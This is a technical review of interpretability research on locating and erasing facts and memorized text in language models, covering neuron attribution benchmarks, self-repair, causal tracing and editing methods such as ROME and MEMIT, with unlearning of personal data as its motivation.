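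In another respect, the benchmark makes the task easier. Chang and colleagues spread the planted vectors evenly over the layers, and each method selects the same share of neurons from every layer, so a method can't go wrong by choosing the wrong layers. When they let the methods rank all neurons together instead, recall on GPT-2 XL fell from 4.3% to 1.4% for integrated gradients, from 19.3% to 5.2% for Slimming and from 29.7% to 21.8% for Hard Concrete. The methods gave their highest scores to neurons in the bottom layers and selected almost none near the top. A developer looking for a phone number can't be sure that it is spread evenly over the layers, so the lower figures may be closer to the recall they'd get.

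### Switching off neurons that hold memorized text

For DEL, Chang and colleagues collected 505 sequences that each of two Pythia models had memorized from its training data, each with a 32-token prompt and a 48-token continuation. They also compiled 105 sequences for GPT-2 XL by hand, including poems, software licenses, mailing addresses, the signs of the zodiac and the digits of pi. For each sequence, they switched off the highest-scoring 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer but the lowest. Then they counted how many tokens of the continuation the model still predicted correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

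These are the losses in accuracy on Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of neurons off, in percentage points:

| Method | Target sequence | Other memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation score | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model's accuracy was initially close to 100%. Removing the roughly 2,500 neurons that Hard Concrete selected made it forget 57.7% of the target's tokens and about one in seven tokens in several hundred other sequences.

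Integrated gradients did less damage to the other sequences, but they also erased less of the target. With 0.1% of neurons turned off, Hard Concrete took 29.2 points from the target and 3.8 from the others, about the same as integrated gradients with five times as many neurons off. The two methods therefore offer a similar tradeoff between erasing and preserving on this model. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, integrated gradients preserved the other sequences better. When each method took about 30 points from the target, the others lost 2.1 points with integrated gradients and 3.7 with Hard Concrete.

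The damage is greatest for related text. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address in GPT-2 XL also impaired the model's recall of other addresses, and the neurons for poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped. None of the methods could separate the order of the zodiac signs from the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are too imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related sequences. If the model shares neurons, no method that selects whole neurons can remove one address without affecting the others.

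On GPT-2 XL, Zero-out found only 4.1% of the planted neurons in INJ, a seventh of Hard Concrete's figure. In DEL, switching off the neurons it selected lowered the model's score on the target by 46.1 points, four-fifths of Hard Concrete's 57.1. The two benchmarks use different sentences, so these results are only loosely comparable. But a method can apparently select neurons that the model needs to recite a text and still miss most of the neurons where a text was planted.

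### A network with three neurons

Adding a third neuron to the earlier example of two redundant neurons shows how this can happen. Let the probability of the right answer be

$$y = c\cdot\min(1,\,a+b), \qquad a=b=c=1$$

Neurons $a$ and $b$ each store the fact, and either one is enough for the network to recall it. Neuron $c$ stores no particular fact, but every fact the network knows passes through it. To remove this fact and keep the others, a developer should switch off both $a$ and $b$, which brings $y$ to 0, and leave $c$ on.

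As before, switching off $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, while switching off $c$ brings $y$ to 0. Zero-out, computed here on the probability, therefore gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ the scores 0, 0 and 1. The gradient gives the same scores because $a+b$ equals 2, well past the point where the minimum levels off, so a small change to $a$ or $b$ has no effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used nearly the same two-input example to show that occlusion and gradients both fail under saturation, when a part has already contributed all it can.

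Integrated gradients were supposed to cure this. Scale all three neurons from 0 to their actual values by setting $a=b=c=\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $\alpha$ as long as $2\alpha<1$ and zero afterwards, and the derivative with respect to $c$ is $\min(1,2\alpha)$:

$$\text{IG}_a=\text{IG}_b=\int_0^{1/2}\alpha\,d\alpha=0.125,\qquad \text{IG}_c=\int_0^{1}\min(1,2\alpha)\,d\alpha=0.75$$

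Neurons $a$ and $b$ now get some credit, but $c$ gets six times as much. In a real layer with many neurons like $c$, a method that selects the top 1% could select only those and miss $a$.

The version of integrated gradients in the benchmarks scales one layer at a time, which can bring the problem back in full. If $a$ and $b$ are in different layers, each one moves from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1, and both score 0 again. Chang and colleagues scattered the planted vectors over every layer of the model, so any pair that backed each other up would usually be in different layers. This may be why integrated gradients and zero-out got almost identical recall on GPT-2 XL.

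The Shapley value, a fairer way of dividing credit, ranks the neurons the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss it as an ideal that their own method approximates. It adds the neurons one by one in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it is added. Neuron $c$ makes the difference in four of the six orders, and $a$ and $b$ in one each, so they score 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Neuron $c$ does contribute most to the answer, but that doesn't show where the fact is stored.

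We can now train a mask on this network, with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each neuron it keeps. Keeping all three neurons preserves the answer with a penalty of $3\lambda$. Keeping $c$ and one of $a$ and $b$ also preserves it, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. Any smaller set loses the answer. So the best on-or-off mask keeps $c$ and either $a$ or $b$, chosen by chance. A mask with fractional values can instead set $a$ and $b$ to $\tfrac12$ each, for the same penalty as setting one of them to 1. Because the two neurons are interchangeable, gradient descent from a mask of all ones reaches this solution, which contains the half-on neurons that Hard Concrete gets rid of.

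The mask puts at least one of $a$ and $b$ at the top, so it finds at least half of the storage, while zero-out gives both the same score as a neuron that has nothing to do with the fact. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' explanation that the pruning methods succeed because they consider many neurons together. It also helps explain why Hard Concrete's recall on GPT-2 XL stops at 48%, even when it is allowed to select five times as many neurons as were planted. Once the mask has kept enough neurons to preserve the sentence, keeping the rest brings no further benefit.

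A mask like this is poorly suited to unlearning because it finds a set of neurons that is enough to produce the fact, and removing such a set need not remove the fact. If we take $c$ out of the example, the mask keeps only $a$, and switching off $a$ leaves $b$ to produce the answer. With $c$ in place, switching off the selected neurons does remove the fact, but only because it removes everything else as well. This would be consistent with the damage that Hard Concrete did to other sequences in DEL. A developer could instead look for the smallest set whose removal loses the fact, but in this network that set is $c$ alone. The search would find $a$ and $b$ only if it also required the other facts to survive, which takes a retain set.

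Testing pairs of neurons directly isn't practical. Pythia-6.9B has roughly 524,000 neurons, and at the speed of zero-out, testing every pair on one sequence would take about 250 years.

This shows only that redundancy could produce the misses. Chang and colleagues didn't look for neurons that back each other up, and they suspect that some planted vectors do nothing, which would also explain low recall. Resetting random halves of the planted vectors to their old values could distinguish the two explanations. If the model can still reproduce the sentence whichever half is reset, the vectors back each other up. If it usually can't, the sentence depends on a few particular vectors, and the others may do nothing.

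### Evidence that models have backups

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) found pairs like $a$ and $b$ in two multilingual models, a BERT and a GPT. Suppressing either member of a pair hardly changed the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowered it substantially. They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can do the same job. Each member may also store facts that the other doesn't, so deleting both to remove one fact could damage several others.

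To keep the search manageable, Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs of neurons that a version of integrated gradients had already selected. That version changes one neuron at a time, so two neurons that could each fully replace the other would both score zero and be excluded. The search can therefore find only partial backups, and it may miss many others. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) goes beyond pairs and describes larger groups of neurons, where each group can express the same fact independently.

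A model can also compensate for a missing part by changing what other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the original answer's score more than it otherwise would. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of what the answer's score had lost.

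McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so its ability to compensate for missing parts didn't come from training with parts missing. The researchers warn that the model may be most likely to compensate when important components are removed. If so, zero-out performs worst on the most important components, because it measures only the loss that remains after the model compensates.

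Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They tested several model families, including Pythia, and compared how much a head adds directly to the right answer's score with how far that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. The repair is usually incomplete and varies widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshoots, and the model does better without the head.

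Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its output, it divides each token's running vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a component usually makes the vector smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured to this effect. Setting a component to zero, as zero-out does, can make the distortion worse. They tested one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head shrank the vector on all of those tokens, while substituting its output from other text shrank it on 91%.

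These experiments removed whole layers or attention heads, and removing a single MLP neuron may not trigger the same response. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the layer before it wrote. When they removed a layer's contribution, the next layer often switched from opposing it to supplying some of it. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so this correction between layers can't explain why integrated gradients and zero-out did so badly on GPT-2 XL, INJ's worst case.

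### The knowledge neuron thesis

Integrated gradients entered this field with the knowledge neuron thesis, which holds that a language model stores a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" in a handful of MLP neurons, and that changing those neurons changes the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by using integrated gradients to search for the neurons behind something that isn't a fact.

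They used the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, the search found two neurons. It identified one for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and the other for every pairing with "these" or "those". It identified neither neuron for words of the opposite number to its own. By the measures researchers had used for facts, grammar was about as localized as factual relations, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

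Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words such as "several" and "both" that the search had never used. It also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't a plural word but often appears before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron represents which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

Suppressing the neurons changed which form BERT preferred in at most 5.2% of the test sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues quote an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

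They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which do not count as knowledge. To support this further, they edited facts with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling Ottawa the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

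Whether a pattern of tokens counts as knowledge matters less for a phone number, which is only a pattern of tokens. Chang and colleagues similarly distinguish reciting a text word for word from knowing a fact that can be put in many ways. If all the prompts that produce a phone number stopped producing it, its owner wouldn't care whether the model had ever known it.

Two other parts of the critique do apply here. The search that Niu and colleagues adopted from the original work adjusts its threshold until between two and five neurons remain, so a short list isn't evidence that the fact occupies only a few neurons. The search also scores neurons by changing one at a time. In the three-neuron network, this gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the search would select $c$. The plural neuron, which affects every noun and many different modifiers, looks a lot like $c$.

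The low success rates show that suppressing a few neurons is rarely enough to change an answer. Defenders of the thesis can reply that we'd see the same result if a model stored the fact in those neurons and had backups elsewhere. Chen and colleagues read their results this way and still speak of neurons that store facts. But this defense gives up the most useful part of the thesis, that a developer can remove a fact by editing the few neurons the search finds.

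### Is planted knowledge like learned knowledge?

INJ results apply to real phone numbers only if a planted sentence resembles one that a model learned in ordinary training. The best evidence that it does is Chang and colleagues' finding that INJ and DEL rank the methods in the same order, with Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, then zero-out and integrated gradients, and the activation score last. The first two, which are pruning methods, beat integrated gradients by a statistically significant margin in 47 of 48 comparisons on INJ and 11 of 12 on DEL.

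The two benchmarks agree less at the bottom of the ranking. With 0.1% of the vectors planted, the activation score found more planted neurons than integrated gradients did on both Pythia models. When the methods could select 0.5% of the neurons on the larger model, the activation score found 59.5% of the planted neurons and integrated gradients found 39.6%. In DEL, integrated gradients erased more of the target than the activation score did on the same models. A developer choosing between these two scores would therefore pick a different one depending on the benchmark.

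The sentence also enters the model differently than it would in ordinary training, where every weight can change and value vectors whose neurons respond strongly to a text get the largest gradients from it. A number memorized that way should therefore end up mostly in neurons that already responded to names and digits. INJ instead chooses the vectors at random, which may make the planted sentence harder to find. But the model learns the sentence alone and last, with no later training to overwrite it or merge it with similar text, which may make it easier to find. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

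Learned text does seem to be spread across layers, as it is in INJ. Chang and colleagues compared switching off a fixed number of neurons across 47 layers of GPT-2 XL with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading them out erased far more of the target. Even five times as many neurons in one layer erased less, except in the lowest layers, where the model forgot everything else too. Those layers are the closest match in a real model to neuron $c$.

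INJ plants sentences only in value vectors, and the search in both benchmarks covers only MLP neurons, not attention, on the assumption that MLP layers do most of the memorizing. *Guess or Recall?* (2025), which studies memorized text in Pythia models, covers only attention, on the grounds that the links attention makes between a prompt and its continuation are essential to reciting text word for word. If so, part of what makes a model recite a phone number lies outside the MLP neurons, and a method could get perfect recall on INJ and still miss it.

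INJ also puts only one new definition into each copy of the model, so a method never has to pick out one planted sentence from similar ones. In DEL, the hard cases were addresses among other addresses. A test closer to those cases would plant many similar items together and ask a method to find one of them. *LACUNA*, which plants personal data in known weights, at least uses the kind of content that people want removed.

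## Causal tracing and the choice of which layer to edit

Researchers who edit facts in a language model often choose one layer and change a whole weight matrix in it, rather than searching for individual neurons. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has hundreds of thousands of neurons but only 28 layers. Researchers have often relied on causal tracing to choose the layer.

### Tracing one fact

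Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model in three ways. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves every internal state, which means one vector for each token at each layer.
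2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random numbers to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model can still tell that a city comes next, but it has lost the landmark. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one state, at one token and one layer, with the state saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information that the noise had destroyed.

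Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of scores. Hase and colleagues express each score as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell)\;=\;\frac{p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r,v_{t,\ell})-p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)}{p(o\mid s,r)-p(o\mid s_{\text{noise}},r)}$$

Here $s$ is the subject (the Space Needle), $r$ is the rest of the prompt, $o$ is the correct answer, and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the saved state for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. If restoring a state raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.462, its effect would be 0.5.

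A researcher can also restore only what the MLP adds at a layer, but Meng and colleagues found that restoring the MLP output at a single layer had almost no effect. They therefore restored the outputs of ten neighboring layers at a time, and Hase and colleagues usually restored five. With a five-layer window, a score for "layer 6" describes layers 4 to 8 together.

Meng and colleagues averaged the traces of 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states in two places recovered much of the loss. One was the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, since the model reads its answer from there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring a single state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.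 At that token, restoring MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a token's state but froze that token's later MLP outputs at their noised values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in the higher layers helped almost as much as before. The middle MLPs therefore seem to process the subject's name in a way that the model's answer depends on. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

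The causal trace for a single fact can differ considerably from the average. When the model recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the state at "Mitsubishi" matters, while the state at "Electric", the last subject token, hardly does. Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for some of the same prompts and got scattered maps that did not highlight the last subject token or the middle-layer MLPs.

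### From average traces to ROME and MEMIT

To test their account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. This is close to the key-value picture of Geva and colleagues, but here the key $k_*$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, rather than the weights of one neuron. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it. It then changes the matrix so that the key produces that value:

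$$\hat W \;=\; W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse keeps the change small for those patterns, so the edit disrupts other memories in the layer less.

On false statements such as this one, ROME edits to GPT-2 XL made the new answer more likely than the true one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept their answer, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After editing the neurons that integrated gradients select, the new answer was more likely in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% with no edit.

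Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at many layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and its edits generalized best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to where the average causal traces peak. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts. But generalization and the average tracing effect each rise once and fall once across the layers, so their curves would look similar whenever their peaks happened to be close.

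In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the method to thousands of facts at once. They repeated the freezing test on GPT-J and found that freezing the MLPs made little difference after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8. MEMIT computes the change needed in the state at the last of these layers, then edits the layers from the lowest up. The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. With ROME, applied to one fact after another, the figure was 21.0%.

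### Do traces predict which edits succeed?

These methods worked well, and their inventors had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. If the methods' success is connected to the tracing results, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts whose traces are strong there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly.

The traces of many of these facts peak outside the layers that MEMIT edits. Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so they call MEMIT's range layers 4 to 9, and they found many peaks in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. To see whether this mattered, they edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, including layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

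$$\text{rewrite score}\;=\;\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was $-0.13$, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer already explained.

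The result held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset of facts, and when they counted only the traces at the subject's last token. They also replaced tracing with a form of occlusion, setting the MLP outputs for the subject's name to zero in five neighboring layers and measuring how much the answer's probability fell. This method, which resembles zero-out but acts on whole layers, predicted edit success no better than tracing did.

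### Erasing a fact and forcing one

Replacing a true answer with a false one may be the wrong task for testing tracing, because tracing locates the true fact and inserting a false one may not require knowing that location. Hase and colleagues therefore defined four more editing problems, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The table shows how much of the variation in editing success the choice of layer explains, and how much more the tracing results explain, for ROME and for ordinary fine-tuning of one layer with a cap on how far each weight can move.

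| Problem | What the edit tries to do | Fine-tuning: layer alone | Added by tracing | ROME: layer alone | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | make "Sweden" likely | 0.756 | 0.002 | 0.947 | 0.001 |
| Tracing Reversal | make likely whatever the model answers when the subject is noised | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | make "Spain" unlikely | 0.643 | 0.003 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
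| Fact Amplification | make "Spain" more likely | 0.383 | 0.010 | 0.880 | 0.000 |
| Fact Forcing | make "Spain" likely when the subject is noised | 0.697 | 0.027 | 0.422 | 0.003 |

Fact Erasure is the closest to unlearning. The edit lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one, much as gradient ascent does on a forget set. Hase and colleagues ran it on the 489 facts whose answer had a probability of at least 0.02, since a lower probability would leave little to erase. Tracing added nothing that they could distinguish from chance for ROME or for MEMIT, which spread its change over five layers here, even though a fact's location should matter for this edit if it matters for any. For fine-tuning, tracing added 0.003 with one layer and 0.002 with five.

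An owner who wants a phone number removed also cares whether the model reveals it when the question is reworded. Hase and colleagues also scored each erasure on reworded prompts, and tracing again added at most 0.005.

The experiment provides much less evidence about damage to other facts, and avoiding that damage is the main reason to want localization. Hase and colleagues did score every edit on similar subjects, such as another place in Spain. But they used the same formula for all five problems, which measures the probability of the false answer. If an erasure also made the model forget that a second university is in Spain, it would still get a nearly perfect score, provided the model didn't start placing that university in Sweden. So tracing might help an unlearning method preserve neighboring facts, and this measure could miss the benefit.

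Tracing was most informative for Fact Forcing, which adds the same kind of noise to the subject as tracing does and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. Here tracing explained an additional 2.7% of the variation when fine-tuning one layer and 3.2% when fine-tuning five. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noised input, because problems that share Fact Forcing's other features, such as raising the probability of the true answer, showed smaller effects. Recognizing a subject through random noise has little practical use, and even for this task they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose one. The result also suggests that a trace partly describes how the model handles noise, which is a problem if noised inputs are unlike its training data.

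### How much of this is a ceiling effect?

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, there are few failures to predict, so we'd expect a weak correlation between tracing results and edit success whether or not tracing finds where the model stores the fact.

The 0.947 for the choice of layer has a similar weakness. Hase and colleagues also report the typical size of the prediction errors, which implies that ROME's average score at the last layer, layer 28, was close to zero. This is expected, because ROME writes its change at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Nearly all of the 94.7% therefore comes from one layer where the edit can hardly work, which is a reason to avoid layer 28 but gives very little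 guidance on choosing among the others.

A fairer measure is the share of the remaining variation that tracing explains once the layer is known. For ROME, the layer leaves 0.053 of the total variation unexplained, and tracing explains 0.001 of the total, or about 2% of what remains. That is still very little, but the remaining variation consists of small differences between edits that mostly worked.

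The fine-tuning experiments answer the objection better because they leave more for tracing to explain. When only one layer is fine-tuned, differences between facts edited at the same layer make up 24% of the variation for Error Injection and 36% for Fact Erasure. Tracing explains less than 1% of that share in both cases. For Fact Forcing, the same calculation gives about 9%, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3, which shows that the experiment can detect a relationship between tracing and editing when there is one.

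The fine-tuning results don't fully settle the matter. Hase and colleagues tuned each method at layer 6 until its rewrite score was high, but no higher than 99%, so some of the fine-tuning results may also be close to the ceiling. They don't report how large the remaining differences were, only their share of the total. A sharper test would weaken the edits, for example by limiting the weight change until about half of them fail, and check whether facts with strong traces at a layer change first.

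Another possible reason that tracing doesn't predict edit success is that the model spreads each fact over so many layers that any edit hits part of it. Hase and colleagues checked this with the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, the choice of layer explained 0.927 of the variation in edit success, and tracing added 0.002. This small group has the same ceiling problem, but there was still no sign that tracing helps when a fact seems to be in one place.

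The ceiling explains much of the contrast between 0.947 and 0.016, but the conclusion depends little on it. Across five problems and four editing methods, choosing a layer from each fact's trace would not have worked noticeably better than using the same good layer every time.

### Many layers could store a fact

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing address different questions, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing finds which states carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, while an editor wants to know where a change would alter the answer. They suggest that the two locations differ because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

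An edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so suppose layer 5 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", layer 6 adds 2, layer 15 adds nothing, and the runner-up city has a score of 1. Tracing correctly points to layers 5 and 6. But an editor can also change layer 15 so that it subtracts 5 whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle. "Seattle" then has a score of 0, and the model names the other city.

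That may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but not for unlearning, because layers 5 and 6 still add their 5 points, and undoing the change to layer 15 would bring "Seattle" back. Hase and colleagues scored only the model's answers, so an edit that removes a fact gets the same score as one that merely cancels it. Their results therefore show that tracing doesn't help an editor change the model's answers, but not whether it would help someone remove the fact from the weights.

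Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something similar, that a model could store any fact equally well in any of its middle MLP layers. They cite Zhao and colleagues' *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) as evidence that swapping a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite the same paper for nearly the opposite claim, that arbitrary swaps greatly damage a model, and say this would make their hypothesis surprising. Both could be right if only neighboring layers are interchangeable. That would fit Meng and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only the middle layers, better than it fits ROME's success at almost every layer.

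Tracing did give good guidance on some broader choices. It pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens, and to MLPs, which later experiments found to be better places to edit than attention layers. An editor makes both choices once for a whole model, so a trace averaged over many facts may be good enough for them.

### What a successful edit is evidence for

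If an edit can succeed almost anywhere in a model, its success does little to prove that a behavior was located correctly. Yet many researchers locate a behavior, edit the place they found, and take the edit's success as proof that they found the right place.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case where the evidence from editing looks excellent but is misleading. They started from an existing method for making Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer more truthfully. The method trains a small classifier on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, and picks the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. While the model writes its answer, the method adds to each of these heads' outputs a fixed vector that points from false answers toward true ones.

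Editing the 16 selected heads this way worked far better than editing 16 sets of randomly chosen heads, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads, especially since many such experiments lack a random control.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find. They trained a small weight update on pairs of true and false answers and allowed it to act only through the chosen heads. On a score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, the 16 selected heads now did about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. But the random heads that had looked useless before often did just as well. Next they tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five matched training in every layer, though none of the five had stood out in the original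 search.

The first comparison probably favored the selected heads because the search and the edit used the same measurements. Where the classifier couldn't separate true answers from false ones, the vector between them was mostly noise, so adding it had no effect. That edit therefore failed on the random heads, even though they could control truthfulness.

This study examines a general tendency in attention heads, and a model may have many ways to become more truthful but fewer ways to lose one phone number and keep the others. The argument still applies to facts, because if an edit is strong enough to work in many places, its success in one doesn't show that place is special. A developer who removes a phone number by editing located neurons should at least apply the same kind of edit, with the same amount of training, to random neurons.

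Editing the selected heads worked slightly better than editing random heads only when the model had to choose between fixed answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have a special role in what the model knows but not in what it writes, though they don't regard this as rigorous evidence of localization either.

### When the location depends on the wording

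Both tracing and neuron scores start from a particular prompt. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, asked whether different wordings of the same question lead to the same neurons. They took facts with several phrasings each, ran three variants of integrated gradients on every phrasing, and calculated a consistency score for each fact:

$$\text{CS}\;=\;\frac{\text{number of neurons found for at least two phrasings}}{\text{number of neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

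If a fact had a fixed set of neurons, this score would be close to 1. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all three methods put 77% of the facts below the cutoff for consistency, and those facts had an average score of 0.03. The percentage depends on the cutoff, and one computed from the data gave 70%. Even the facts classed as consistent had an average score of only 0.14 to 0.19, so most of their neurons also turned up for only one phrasing.

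To see whether this affects editing, Chen and colleagues set the weights of the selected neurons to zero. These are the Llama 3 results for the inconsistent facts. For the first three scores, higher is better.

| Neurons erased | Original phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any phrasing | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
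| Those with high, steady scores across phrasings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons identified from one phrasing of a fact left the model able to recall it from nearly all the other phrasings. For the consistent facts, the score on other phrasings was 0.30, so the measure does distinguish two kinds of fact. Erasing every neuron identified from any phrasing also affected recall from the other phrasings, but it ruined the model.

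The last row shows Chen and colleagues' remedy, which ranks neurons by their average score across all phrasings, minus a penalty for how much the score varies. It gets most of the benefit with a small fraction of the damage. For the phone number, this suggests computing the scores on many ways of asking for it instead of only on "Contact me at". But erasing the neurons identified from one phrasing worked only about a third of the time even on that same phrasing, so wording is not the only problem.

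Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons are tied to a question rather than to a fact, and that attention determines which of them the model uses. When they weakened the strongest attention connections for a question, its neurons became less active, while the neurons for other phrasings barely changed. Noisy scores could also explain some of the variation between phrasings. Testing this would require measuring how often the same neurons score highly when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, and the published experiments don't include that comparison. A third possible explanation is redundancy, as in the toy network from the previous section. If two neurons can compensate for each other, a slight change in wording could determine which one gets the higher score.

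None of these explanations accounts for Hase and colleagues' main result. Their rewrite score uses the same prompt as the trace, so differences in wording can't explain why tracing results don't predict that score.

### Trying every layer instead

The most detailed recent comparison is *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026), which examines whether methods designed for ordinary left-to-right models find and edit facts in the same places in masked diffusion models. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks after the prompt and fills them in over several steps, in any order. It also reads in both directions, so every token can draw on the whole prompt.

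They applied three localization methods to two such models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). The first was causal tracing, the second multiplied each MLP's output by its gradient, and the third, which they call knockout, set the MLP outputs in ten neighboring layers to zero. All three pointed to early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token. Across layers, the rank correlations with causal tracing in the two models were 0.90 and 0.98 for the gradient method and 0.95 and 0.98 for knockout.

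This appears to contradict Meng and colleagues, whose gradient maps were scattered. One likely reason is that those maps showed single facts, while Park and Jo averaged over many facts and over groups of neighboring layers. Averaging over facts reduces noise, but an unlearning method that has to locate one phone number can't do that. The agreement also isn't independent evidence about where facts are stored, since all three methods measure which layers carry a fact during a run.

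Park and Jo then edited facts by moving a version of MEMIT through the model four layers at a time. The layers where editing worked best matched the traces closely for LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for Dream was 0.33. The three localization methods still agreed with each other for Dream, but editing kept working well in later layers, where the traces had faded.

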